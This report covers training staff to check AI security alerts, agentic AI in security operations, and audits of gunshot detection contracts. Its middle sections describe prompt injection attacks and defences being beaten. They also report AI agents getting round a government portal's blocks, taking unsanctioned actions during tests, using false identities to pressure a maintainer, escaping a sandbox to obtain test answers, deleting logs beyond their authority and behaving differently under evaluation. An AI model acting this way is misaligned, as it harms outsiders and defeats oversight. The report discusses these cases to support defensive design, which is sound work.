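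## How should staff be trained, and how is their competence checked?

Staff in the French video analytics trial had between one hour and one day of training before they handled alerts. The suppliers taught a first group at each organisation, who then taught their colleagues. According to the Comité d'évaluation, the technical part was fairly short because the software was easy to learn.

| Organisation | Length | Content |
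|---|---|---|
| Paris police | Two hours | Setting up detection tasks and keeping the event log |
| RATP | About one hour, plus a data protection session | Using the software and avoiding discrimination |
| SNCF | Three two-hour modules | The software; data protection and IT security; ethics |
| Cannes | One day at each event | Using the software, with a reminder about data protection |

SNCF added the ethics module voluntarily. The Paris police offered nothing similar, saying that civil liberties are part of every officer's basic training. The AI Act's literacy duty sets no required level, so courses this short may well satisfy it.

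The Comité's account mentions no practice in spotting events the software had missed and no test at the end. An hour may be enough to learn the screen, but it's hardly enough to learn what the software misses. SNCF later looked into whether the software should have warned of overcrowding during problems at Gare de Lyon in Paris on 30 July 2024. None of the cameras it had set up to measure crowd density could have seen any overcrowding. Staff who knew what each camera covered would not have taken the lack of alerts as a sign that there was none. The Comité had wanted staff to stage events, for example by leaving a bag or entering a closed area. This would have tested the software and given staff practice in spotting what it missed.

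RATP was better prepared for faults. Its staff could call the project team at any time. They also recorded problems in a register at the workstation, and technicians later analysed each one.

The Comité asks whether the law should require everyone, managers as well as operators, to complete certified training in legal and ethical questions before getting access. That would make the courses more consistent, but the certificate wouldn't show that its holder can recognise a false alert.

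### Threat image projection at airports

Airports test their screeners during normal work with a method called threat image projection, which runs as follows:

1. The system picks a small share of passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4%, and adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun, knife or other threat at a random position.
2. The screener examines the image as usual and presses a button if something looks suspicious.
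3. The system immediately reveals whether it had added a threat. If it had, the screener examines the bag again without it. If it hadn't, staff search the bag.
4. The system records whether the screener found or missed each added threat, and the airport adds up the results, often every six months.
5. EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a set level. They often have to requalify before they return to the job.

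Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed nearly 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many tests a fair score requires. A score's reliability is the share of the variation between people that reflects real differences in skill instead of luck. Researchers recommend at least 0.7 for comparing groups, and at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for an individual. If a score has reliability r, a score based on k times as many tests has a reliability of

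kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

The formula fitted the airport's data well. On average, a screener needed 125 tests to reach 0.7, 214 to reach 0.8 and 481 to reach 0.9. The average screener took 345 tests in half a year. Judging people on fewer tests can be unfair. A screener who finds 85% of threats in the long run has about a one-in-six chance of scoring below 80% on 20 tests, but about a one-in-50 chance on 200 tests.

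As scores rose, they became a worse measure of competence, because nearly all screeners did well and the scores no longer separated them. Screeners needed 189 tests to reach 0.7 in the last half-year, up from 93 in the first. They may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the stored images. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of the easy images when the average score approaches 90%.

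Screeners' scores on projected threats predicted how well they found real items. In 1,184 covert tests, people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint in their baggage, and screeners found 79% of the items. A screener whose projection score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of finding the item, roughly enough to raise the detection rate from 79% to 85%. But a screener who finds 90% of projected threats will probably find fewer than 90% of real ones, because real ones are harder to find on average.

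Some projected threats are easier to spot because they look artificial, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle in a tray where everything else is straight. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found flaws of this kind in about one image in six. They estimated that removing them would raise the miss rate at the airport they studied only from 11.7% to 12.8%, so the method is still usable despite these flaws.

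There is less evidence that projection makes screeners better at their job. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that hadn't. The two groups of airports may have differed in other ways, and the US government restricts access to its performance data. In Becker and colleagues' own experiments, students searched for rare letters on a screen, with extra targets mixed in. When one letter made up 80% of the extra targets, detection of that letter rose from about 71% to 79%. Detection of the other letter rose from 67% to 70%, which could be chance. If the same applies to baggage, projecting mostly images of whole pistols will do little to help screeners find gun parts.

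### From bags to alerts

In *Threat image projection in CCTV*, Neil, Thomas and Baker (2007) proposed using the same method in camera control rooms. In earlier tests by the UK Home Office, where they worked, participants knew they were being tested and were probably concentrating harder than usual.

Adding images to live video to keep operators alert has not worked so far. In *Optimal characteristics of inserted graphic objects in stimulating CCTV operator vigilance*, Donald tested this on footage from an industrial plant. According to *CCTV*, the journal article on the experiment, 73 participants watched a 90-minute video. One group watched the plain video, another saw unrelated images appear in it, and a third saw images of the behaviour they were looking for. The groups didn't differ significantly in how many real events they detected. People who spotted more of the added images were no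 better at spotting real events, so Donald advises against judging staff by how many added images they spot.

Donald explains this by the differences between video and X-rays. An X-ray image of a bag is still, and the system can add a threat before the screener first sees it. In continuous video, an added image appears suddenly and stands out, whereas the real events in this experiment lasted two seconds at most and were easy to miss. Unlike airport screeners, the participants also received no feedback.

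A more promising approach is to put recorded clips with known answers among the alerts that the supervisor reviews, as tests, without altering the live video. An alert is more like a bag being screened than live video is, because it arrives separately, needs a decision and allows immediate feedback. But there seems to be no published trial of these seeded alerts in a security control room, so the case for them still rests on the comparison with bag screening.

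The most serious danger is that a seeded gun alert could reach armed police. The software must therefore block such alerts from going beyond the supervisor, and the deployer should test this before using the first clip. A real alert should immediately replace a seeded one on the screen.

Supervisors may also learn to recognise the clips. RATP's staff checked doubtful alerts on neighbouring cameras, which would immediately expose a clip because the recorded intruder would not appear on them. Clips can therefore test only how staff first judge an image. To test the whole check, the deployer has to stage an event in front of the cameras.

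The seeded alerts should include false ones, such as a clarinet held like a rifle, because a supervisor who approves every gun alert would get a perfect score on a test with only real guns. The airport's system added only threats and had no usable record of false alarms, so Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the best scorers were simply suspicious of everything.

Small control rooms will struggle to collect enough results. If ten supervisors share five seeded alerts a day, each will have received about 90 after six months. At an airport, that would be too few for decisions about individuals, and nobody knows the right number for video alerts. A school principal who receives a gun alert every two weeks can't be scored this way, but can take part in a drill.

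Grid and water companies should put false alarms and bad AI advice into a simulator. For example, they could replay a recorded storm in which the software ranks the most urgent alarm near the bottom. Seeding false alarms into a live power grid would be reckless, because an operator who believed one might open a breaker or send a crew to a healthy substation.

### What each role needs to learn

Staff should be trained by role, because a single course for everyone who uses the system would teach most of them things they don't need. For each role, the table lists tasks that address a known failure and a way to check that the person can do them.

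| Role | Task | Failure behind it | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Know what the system can't see | No suitable camera covered the crowding at Gare de Lyon | Mark the blind areas on a site map |
| Supervisor | Know how many alerts are real | A Chicago intelligence officer misread what a risk score meant | Estimate the number of real events in 100 alerts, then check the log |
| Supervisor | Overrule the system | Students in a flight simulator followed wrong advice despite accurate instruments | Judge seeded alerts, some of them false |
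| Shift manager | Cancel or reopen an alert and recall a response | The principal at Kenwood High School acted on a cancelled alert | Run a drill and cancel the alert halfway through |
| Shift manager | Run a shift without the AI | Polish doctors found fewer growths without AI after they had begun using it | Time a handover to manual operation |
| Engineer | Find a fault and act on reports | Allegheny County's software showed some wrong risk scores for a time | Delay one test feed and see who reports and traces it |
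| Buyer | Turn an accuracy claim into a workload | A high accuracy figure can hide mostly false alerts | Calculate false alerts per shift from a brochure and a base rate |

Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (2001) taught people in under two hours to solve base-rate problems using counts, as in "nine of these 1,009 alerts are real". These people retained the skill better than those who were taught the probability formula. A supervisor should still judge each alert on its image rather than dismiss it because most alerts are false.

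RATP's procedure for overruling an alert is a sensible one to teach. Two people examined a doubtful case together, looked at neighbouring cameras and, if necessary, asked the security control room. Supervisors also need a rule for when there is no time to do this, such as sending unarmed staff first.

Supervisors who watch live video can learn from the specialists in Donald's experiment, who worked in dedicated surveillance rooms. The specialists' detection rate held steady for an hour and rose in the last 30 minutes, while the rate for students and general security staff fell after the first half-hour. The specialists looked for suspicious behaviour that might precede an incident, guessed what would happen next and checked whether they were right. Many of the others said they just stared at the screen. A course could teach the specialists' method, though Donald couldn't tell whether the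 specialists had learned it or whether employers had picked people who already worked that way.

The deployer should keep the test results as well as an attendance list, which Baltimore County failed to produce for its Omnilert training.

### Simulators, handovers and requalification

Some direct evidence supports simulator training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process plant with software that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the software fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, although the training didn't remove the risk of trusting it too much. The laboratory study was small, but it supports the kind of practice that the French courses seem to have lacked.

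Simulator exercises should also be hard to predict. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 airline pilots on emergencies they regularly practised. The pilots responded well when the emergency was presented in the familiar way, but their responses were slower and more varied when it came as a surprise. Trainers can tell control-room staff when a session will take place without telling them which part of the system will fail.

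Manual-operation drills are meant to prevent the skill loss that CISA and its partners warn about in industrial plants. Casner and colleagues (2014) asked 16 pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even when they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. If plant operators are similar, drills should test whether they can work out the state of the plant without the AI's summary, as well as whether they can start a pump by hand.

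A timed handover adds a time limit to the exercise of switching off the plant's AI. The deployer can take that limit from the plant's process. If a reservoir holds two hours of supply when the pumps stop, a crew that needs 90 minutes to restart them has half an hour to spare, and the deployer has to decide whether that is enough. Passing a few drills is weak evidence of competence, because a crew that succeeds in all four of its drills in a year could still fail about half the time, by the same reasoning as for clean runs of a detector. Drills are much better at exposing problems, such as a missing phone number or a valve that nobody can find.

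After attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored supply within hours. They still had the skills and equipment for manual operation, which a more automated company might lack.

Some related jobs already require periodic requalification. In the EU, an air traffic controller's authorisation for a particular unit lasts at most three years, and a controller who hasn't worked there for 90 days can't simply return to duty. Grid operators in North America renew their certificates every three years through further training, part of it in simulations. Research on X-ray screening supports the general idea, since *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* cites several studies showing that screeners need recurrent training to keep their detection rates high. For staff who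 review AI alerts, periodic requalification is reasonable but untested, and there is no evidence that three years is the right interval.

Three years between tests is probably too long, because the software can change several times in that period. A deployer could retest supervisors once a year and after a major update, a change of cameras or a long absence. One person who fails needs more training, but if half the shift fails on the same kind of alert, the more likely cause is the display or the alert rate, which retraining would not fix.

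## What changes when AI agents act instead of raising alerts?

An AI agent can cut a computer off from its network before a supervisor sees an alert. Staff review the action after its effects have begun, and may have to undo it.

The clearest examples of such agents are in security operations centres, where analysts watch an organisation's computers for signs of attack. *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026), by Australia's cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, lists tasks that AI may support there. These include sorting alerts, piecing together an incident from logs, drafting updates for managers and running several prepared response plans at once. One plan might isolate an infected laptop, suspend its user's account and block the address it was contacting.

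Agents can also search and summarise video, and the chipmaker NVIDIA publishes a software template for building them. A guard could ask such an agent who entered a plant room overnight. If it answers "nobody", it may have missed someone, just as a detector that raises no alert may have missed a threat.

When an agent only drafts a message to a patrol, staff decide whether to send it. If the agent can also send the message, staff may be unable to recall it in time, as with the cancelled alert at Kenwood High School.

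### Claimed and measured performance

Suppliers often advertise how much work an agent saves, but this figure doesn't measure how many real alerts the agent wrongly closes. An agent that closed every alert would cut the workload by 100%. Suppose a centre receives 10,000 alerts a day, ten of them real, and an agent closes 95% of the false ones and one of the real ones. Analysts now see about 500 alerts, and the supplier can truthfully claim a 95% cut in workload even though the agent closed a real alert.

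The deployer needs to know how many of the alerts the agent closed were real attacks, and spot checks are a poor way to find out. In the example, one real attack is among about 9,500 closed alerts, so a random check of 300 has roughly a 3% chance of including it. Testing the agent with staged attacks works much better, as it does for detectors.

Published measurements cover only part of an agent's job. Microsoft reported in 2024 that experienced analysts were 22% faster and 7% more accurate with its security assistant, but Microsoft sells the product, and the assistant advised people instead of acting. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025), also from Microsoft researchers, had models from several companies investigate eight simulated attacks by searching logs. The best model scored 0.37 out of 1. Later models have done considerably better, so that score is a poor guide to a product on sale in 2026. The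 benchmark didn't test whether an agent would isolate the right machine.

Independent evidence is stronger on how well AI can attack than on how well it can defend. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) gives results reported in May 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. A version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos completed an attack on one simulated network in six of ten attempts, and on a second, which represents an industrial control system, in three of ten. With so few attempts, the true success rate on the second could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. A model that can break into networks may also be good at recognising break-ins, but these tests don't measure how often it would shut down a healthy machine.

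The Australian Signals Directorate advises buyers to test the tool in their own environment, with noisy data, missing information and malicious activity, rather than rely on suppliers' claims or demonstrations.

Shadow running can provide part of this evidence, but it is more limited for agents than for detectors, because an agent's second step depends on the result of its first, and in shadow mode the first step isn't carried out. The deployer therefore needs a copy of the network where the agent can carry out whole tasks. An expert quoted by Scimex, an Australian science news service, also says that evaluators must examine the full sequence of an agent's actions. Small error rates add up over a long sequence. If an agent chose correctly 99% of the time at each step and its errors were independent, it would complete 20 steps without a mistake only about 82% of the time, though it might notice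 and correct some of its errors.

### Four ways an agent can go wrong

The first danger is that an agent may follow instructions hidden in the data it reads, an attack known as prompt injection. A language model receives both its instructions and its data as text, and can't reliably tell them apart. This is a problem for a security agent because attackers write some of what it has to read, such as the emails and files it is investigating. An attacker could use hidden text to tell the agent that an intrusion is an authorised test.

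Many defences against hidden instructions have done badly in independent tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. In their original evaluations, most of the defences had stopped almost all attacks. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of them more than 90% of the time. A deployer should assume that some hidden instructions will work and limit what the agent could do as a result.

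Excessive permissions make an agent's other failures worse. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies, gives the example of an agent that installs software updates. Someone outside the IT team asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, even though the person who asked has no authority to delete them. The deletion destroys evidence that an investigator might need.

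Errors can grow as they pass between agents. One agent might mistake maintenance for an attack and report a confirmed intrusion to a second agent, which isolates the machine. The second agent never receives the first agent's uncertainty, much as the police at Kenwood never received the model's.

The joint guidance suggests that agents check one another's work and that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. These measures may add little if the agents all use the same model and read the same misleading log. A check against a separate source, such as the maintenance schedule, would be more useful.

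An agent may also take actions outside its assigned task because they help it complete that task. The guidance describes an agent that disables security updates because it has to keep a server running and updates could cause restarts. Several agents took much more serious actions in 2026.

### Agents that reached real systems in 2026

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent entered part of an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics without authorisation. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicines. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), the portal blocked some of the agent's requests for information, and the agent got round the restrictions. It opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent saw aggregate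 statistics and internal file names, but no individual's private or financial data.

OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened, by emailing a public mailbox. The government's own systems had not detected it, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the official investigation will examine why. Legal deadlines for reporting a breach usually start when the affected organisation finds out, so a 24-hour limit like the one in Europe's NIS2 would not have helped here, because only OpenAI knew what its agent had done.

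AISI also found deceptive behaviour in its own tests. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cyber exercise conducted in July with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

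Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, going outside the task in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The 21% rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, because AISI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and had given the agents open internet access. Some agents also found and used accounts that earlier ones had left behind, so the runs weren't independent.

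A faulty prompt explains some of the behaviour, because in several runs it wrongly implied that the exercise had no permitted solution. But agents also went outside the task in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI had not told them to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet. Such instructions might have helped, but a network block would have worked even if the agents had ignored them.

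The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring first raised an alarm on 28 July. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. AISI is now adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen.

AISI's agents already had internet access, so they did not need to break out of their test environment. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reports a separate case in which OpenAI's models broke out of theirs. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in other software to reach the internet, then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers, to get the solution to a test. As in AISI's tests, the testers had deliberately left some safeguards off.

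Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI and a second independent tester saw models try to compromise outside systems in July, sometimes successfully. These cases show that an agent may act against outsiders even during a task as ordinary as looking up statistics, so deployers can't assume an agent is safe because its task is harmless. None of the cases involved an agent protecting a control room, so they can't show how often such an agent would misbehave.

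### What the 2026 guidance and the August review recommend

CISA (2026) announced the joint guidance on agentic AI on 1 May, before these incidents. The six agencies behind it, from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to expand an agent's authority in stages. Each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions its task requires. The system should check those permissions each time the agent acts, because a permission that was appropriate at start-up may no longer be appropriate.

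According to the guidance, people must decide in advance which actions need approval. If the agent decided for itself, it could treat a dangerous step as routine and take it without asking for approval.

A strict reading of the limit to low-risk tasks would keep agents out of most incident response. Yet the Australian agency's other guide describes AI running response plans "at machine speed", as long as people oversee high-impact decisions. That guide would let AI act alone only when the action is narrow, approved beforehand and reversible. The two documents are compatible if staff write the response plan and the agent only decides when to start it. If the agent also writes the plan, staff probably could not have approved it beforehand.

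Agents may behave differently under evaluation, and the agencies say in their guidance that weaknesses in current methods make reliable validation "nearly impossible". A deployer therefore can't base its whole assurance argument on an agent's good behaviour in tests, and needs limits that hold even if the agent behaves badly.

In their August 2026 review of frontier AI in critical infrastructure, Thapa and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's science agency, argue that bounded deployment, with narrow permissions and human approval, should be the default for high-risk or irreversible actions. They also want operators to assure the whole system instead of the model alone. This means an operator has to show that the model is usually right and that the plant stays safe when the model is wrong, out of date or under an attacker's influence.

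One of the review's five criteria is how long it takes staff or software to contain an incident after it starts. Suppose a detector takes ten seconds, an analyst needs 12 minutes to understand the alert, a manager takes 20 minutes to approve a response and a technician spends eight minutes carrying it out. Doubling the detector's speed would save five seconds out of about 40 minutes, while approving some responses in advance could save 20 minutes.

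The other criteria are explanations that operators can use under pressure, resistance to combined attacks, control over suppliers' components, and a response plan for AI failures. The review sets no pass marks for any of them, so each operator has to choose its own.

The review's evidence is also uneven. Of its 226 sources, 157 deal with new capabilities for attack or defence and only 23 with how failures spread between systems. Thapa and colleagues found better evidence for AI that assists attackers than for AI that attacks infrastructure on its own. Their main search ended in January 2026, but AISI's May results from simulated networks suggest that this gap is closing.

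### Granting authority by reversibility and reach

The joint guidance recommends classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. A simple version for a security agent uses two questions: can staff undo the consequences, and how many people or machines could the action affect before someone stops it?

| Consequences | Examples | The agent's authority |
|---|---|---|
| None outside the agent's workspace | Search permitted logs, sort alerts, draft a message | Acts alone |
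| One machine or user, reversible in minutes | Isolate a listed workstation, end a login session | Acts alone under conditions that staff approved beforehand, and tells them immediately |
| Wide, slow to reverse or irreversible | Cut remote access to every site, wipe a disk, send a message to police | Needs a named person's approval each time |
| Could injure people or interrupt a service | Open a breaker, stop a pump, lock station doors | Has no means to act; staff use a separate system |

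An AI agent's action is reversible only if staff can undo its consequences. Staff can unlock a door in seconds, for example, but they can't undo an injury that happened while it was locked.

An AI agent's reach needs its own limit, because an agent with access to every machine could repeat one mistake on all of them. Security software has already caused a widespread failure without an AI agent involved. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update in less than 80 minutes, but many machines had to be repaired by hand.

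A rate limit puts a ceiling on the damage. The most actions an agent can take before staff stop it is

actions allowed per hour × hours needed to notice and stop it

An agent that takes one action a second could take 3,600 in an hour. Limiting it to three actions an hour would leave staff with at most three to reverse from that hour.

Reading belongs in the first row only if the deployer restricts what the agent can read. The Medicare agent did much of its harm by opening files. An agent that can read confidential footage and send messages outside the organisation can leak that footage, by mistake or because of a hidden instruction.

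The log should record what the agent read, each command it sent, who approved it, and the state of the equipment beforehand. It must be stored where the agent can't change it. Full logs can be too large for anyone to read, so the software should flag refused commands and actions on unfamiliar machines for review. The agent's written reasoning can help investigators, but it doesn't prove why the agent acted.

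To stop an agent, staff should cancel its credentials and cut its connections, because a typed instruction to stop works only if the agent follows it. They must also cancel queued commands and stop any other agents it has started. They then have to repair what the agent has done. After AISI had ended its runs, it still had to work with GitHub, which hosted the software project, to remove what the agents had left there. A deployer should rehearse and time both the shutdown and the repair.

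### An agent in a substation

Suppose an electricity company assigns an agent to protect the substation workstations that engineers use to monitor and control equipment. The agent may disconnect a workstation from the network, but it may not open a breaker, change a protective relay's settings or delete a log.

One night, a workstation starts sending commands to controllers it has never contacted, from the account of an engineer who is on leave. The agent asks to isolate it. A small program with fixed rules, separate from the agent, checks four things:

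- The workstation is on the approved list.
- The control centre still has another way to monitor and operate the substation.
- No crew is working there and nobody is in the middle of a switching operation.
- The agent hasn't isolated another workstation at that site in the past hour, or more than two across the whole network.

If all four conditions hold, the program disables the workstation's network connection. The relays keep working, and the control centre immediately receives the reason for the isolation and a button to reverse it. If any condition fails, the agent has to ask the shift manager. A crew on site, for example, might depend on that workstation to know which lines are live.

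Without the network-wide limit, a company with 200 substations could lose 200 workstations in an hour, one per site. An attacker who knew what triggers the agent might try to cause this.

When an AI agent isolates a machine, the isolation shouldn't end automatically, because an intruder could wait for it to end. A person should have to review it within, say, 15 minutes and decide whether to reconnect the machine.

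The ban on opening breakers must be enforced through the agent's credentials and network access, not just an instruction in its prompt. The credentials should work only with the program that isolates workstations, and the network should give the agent no route to the breaker controls. Engineers can verify this on a test bench by using those credentials to try each forbidden command. Every attempt should fail, so they don't need to estimate how often the agent would try to open a breaker. They should repeat the test whenever someone changes the network or the agent's permissions.

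The permitted action needs more testing. The company can stage intrusions and ordinary maintenance on a copy of the substation network, place misleading instructions in the logs, and count how often the agent wrongly isolates a workstation or misses an attack. It should also practise reconnecting workstations.

### When an attack leaves no time for approval

If people must approve every defensive action, some will come too late. In 2017, the NotPetya malware brought down the network of a large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds, according to Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018). NotPetya did not use modern AI. Thapa and colleagues warn that AI could shorten attacks further while defenders still wait for people to check and approve a response.

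This is a good argument for letting an agent isolate a workstation, and a much weaker one for letting it open a breaker. Let p be the probability that an attack is real when the agent wants to act, H the extra harm from waiting for approval if it is real, and C the harm from acting if it isn't. Acting without approval is better on average when

p > C ÷ (C + H)

If waiting for human approval would do 50 times as much harm as a needless isolation, the agent should act whenever the chance of a real attack is above about 2%. If a needless power cut would do as much harm as waiting, the threshold rises to 50%. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but a deployer can usually tell whether they differ by a factor of two or of 50. This calculation assumes that a human reviewer would correctly reject every false alarm, which makes approval look better than it is.

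The argument therefore covers ending a login session, blocking an address or isolating one machine, as long as staff can quickly reverse the action and have limited how often the agent can take it. It also covers saving a copy of the logs before an intruder can erase them. It doesn't cover wiping disks, because isolating the machine gives staff time to decide whether to wipe them.

Cutting remote access to every substation is a harder case. A fast attack across many sites could justify it, but engineers might lose the connection they need to respond. If a drill has shown that crews can run the network without remote access, the company could approve the disconnection in advance for specified circumstances, such as confirmed intrusions at three sites. A fixed rule could then trigger it, so the agent would not need that authority.

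Speed is a poor reason to give an agent control of breakers, because protective relays already disconnect faulty equipment in a fraction of a second. Opening breakers can also be the attacker's aim. In the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power companies, intruders opened breakers from the operators' own workstations. They had been inside the companies' networks for months, so if someone had detected them, people would have had time to approve almost any response. In the final minutes, isolating those workstations might have helped, but an agent with authority over the breakers would have given the intruders another way to open them.

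## Who checks the system after purchase, and when is it withdrawn?

After purchase, usually only the deployer can switch off a system for performing badly. The supplier knows the software best but loses income if a customer leaves. An auditor can publish figures and recommend changes, which the deployer may ignore. A consumer regulator can act against false advertising, but it doesn't test the equipment in a particular school or station. The EU's monitoring and incident-reporting duties will give regulators more information from December 2027, but only about high-risk systems.

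How much the deployer can check, and whether it can leave, depends on its contract.

| Term | What the deployer should ask for | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to logs | Every alert, every event that the supplier's reviewers dismissed, and the software version | Only the supplier can count the errors |
| Right to test | Unannounced staged events, with permission to publish the results | The deployer has to rely on the supplier's own tests |
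| Notice of updates | A list of changes 30 days ahead, and a way back to the old version | The model changes overnight and earlier test results no longer apply |
| Termination | Exit without a fee if measured performance stays below a stated level | The deployer keeps paying for a system it no longer trusts |

### A target that extra false alerts could meet

New York City's contract for gunshot detection shows how a performance clause can go wrong. The system, ShotSpotter, uses more than 2,000 microphones across the city. Software picks out possible gunshots, then the supplier's staff listen to each recording and decide, usually in under a minute, whether to alert the police. The supplier, now called SoundThinking, also took over Geolitica's customers.

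New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* explains that the contract requires a score of at least 90%, calculated as

alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed)

This formula counts every alert as a success, including those for fireworks, so more false alerts raise the score. In February 2022, the company sent 105 alerts in Manhattan and failed to report 30 shootings, for a score of 78%. Another 165 alerts would have raised it to 90%, even if every one had been false.

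A true measure of recall would count only real shootings. If police had confirmed 20% of those 105 alerts, the highest rate in any month the auditors sampled, the system would have detected 21 of 51 known shootings, or 41%. The real figure could be higher, because some unconfirmed alerts were probably gunfire, or lower, because police don't hear about every shooting the system misses.

The penalty for missing the target was small. If a borough's score fell below 90% for two months of a quarter, the city received a credit worth two weeks of that borough's fees, about 15% of its fees for the quarter. Manhattan's score was below 90% in 30 of the 41 months to December 2022, although the target became binding only in March 2022. In the first half of 2023, all five boroughs scored above 90%.

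The auditors couldn't fully check where the microphones were, because the supplier doesn't tell the police their exact locations. An earlier privacy review had recommended withholding them, but a contract could still let an auditor see them in confidence.

### What the gunshot audits found

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) examined all 50,176 alerts that police responded to between January 2020 and May 2021. Officers recorded evidence of a gun crime for 4,556 of them, or 9.1%. The city had no recorded outcome for one alert in six, and excluding those alerts raises the share to 10.9%. Police documented stops of 1,740 people after 1,056 of the alerts, and found guns in 152 of those cases.

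The inspector general also found that frequent alerts in an area had changed how some officers treated people there. In some reports of police stops, officers mentioned the general number of alerts nearby instead of a particular alert. An alert can therefore affect people long after officers have left the scene.

New York's auditors sampled eight months between July 2022 and June 2023, and found that police had confirmed between 8% and 20% of alerts as shootings. In June 2023, the results were as follows:

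| Result at the scene | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% |
| Unfounded, such as firecrackers | 47 | 5% |

An alert is unconfirmed when officers find too little evidence to say that anyone fired a gun. It may still be real, because a gunman can miss, pick up the cartridge cases and drive away in the four minutes or so before police arrive, and a revolver doesn't eject its cases. The system's precision that month was 13% if every unconfirmed alert was false and 95% if every one was real. Some confirmed alerts may also be false, because New York accepts a 911 call reporting a shooting as confirmation, and the caller may have heard the same firecracker that set off the alert.

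Both sides have treated unconfirmed alerts as if their cause were known. CBS News reported "false alarms 87% of the time", and the comptroller, Brad Lander, later blamed car backfires and other loud noises for the same share of alerts. In reply to the Chicago report, the supplier said its accuracy was 97%. It based that figure on errors reported by its police customers, so an alert counted as correct unless someone showed it was wrong.

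A city could narrow the range by choosing 100 unconfirmed alerts at random and sending a second team in daylight to look for cartridge cases, collect private video and talk to neighbours. If the team found evidence of gunfire for 20 of the alerts, the best estimate of precision for June 2023 would rise from 13% to at least 29%.

Besides precision, response time and unreported shootings matter to the police. Officers reached ShotSpotter alerts 98 seconds faster on average than outdoor shootings reported by 911 call, which could save someone who is bleeding. Nobody had called 911 about 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings. But officers spent 427 hours that month on alerts they couldn't confirm, or about 13 hours for each confirmed shooting that nobody had phoned in. The audit doesn't report what else the officers would have done or how many victims they reached in time, so we can't tell from it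 whether the system is worth the money.

The effect on crime is also doubtful. The Chicago report cites a 2020 study by Mares and Blackburn in St Louis, where police responses to reported gunfire rose by 80% after the sensors arrived, but crime did not fall significantly. It also cites a 2021 study of 68 large metropolitan counties that found no significant effect on gun homicides.

### What the two cities did next

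Chicago had extended its $33 million contract eight months before the inspector general published a report on the system. The report made no recommendations for the police to accept or reject. Mayor Brandon Johnson, who had campaigned against the system, let the service end in September 2024, although most of the City Council wanted to keep it.

New York's auditors published their findings in June 2024, six months before the contract expired, and recommended that the police evaluate the system properly before renewing. The police refused, saying that a gap in service might endanger the public and that there wasn't enough time. According to Smart Cities Dive, the supplier said the audit focused on the wrong metrics.

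In February 2025 Comptroller Lander declined to register a ShotSpotter contract renewal that would have run to December 2027. The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025) gives procedural reasons, including an extra one-year option that city rules didn't allow. The decision wasn't based on the audit, because the comptroller's power over contracts covers only procedure. Returning the paperwork didn't end the service.

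A deployer can avoid both cities' problems by writing the contract to require an evaluation about a year before the renewal date. If nobody completes the evaluation, the contract should lapse instead of renewing.

### Evolv's claims and the federal order

Evolv sells walk-through scanners that use electromagnetic fields and AI to look for weapons. In November 2024 the US consumer protection regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), accused the company of deceiving customers by claiming that its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items, work faster and more accurately than metal detectors, and cut labour costs by 70%.

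The complaint alleged that in October 2022 a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. A buyer should therefore ask for the detection rate and the false alarm rate at the same setting.

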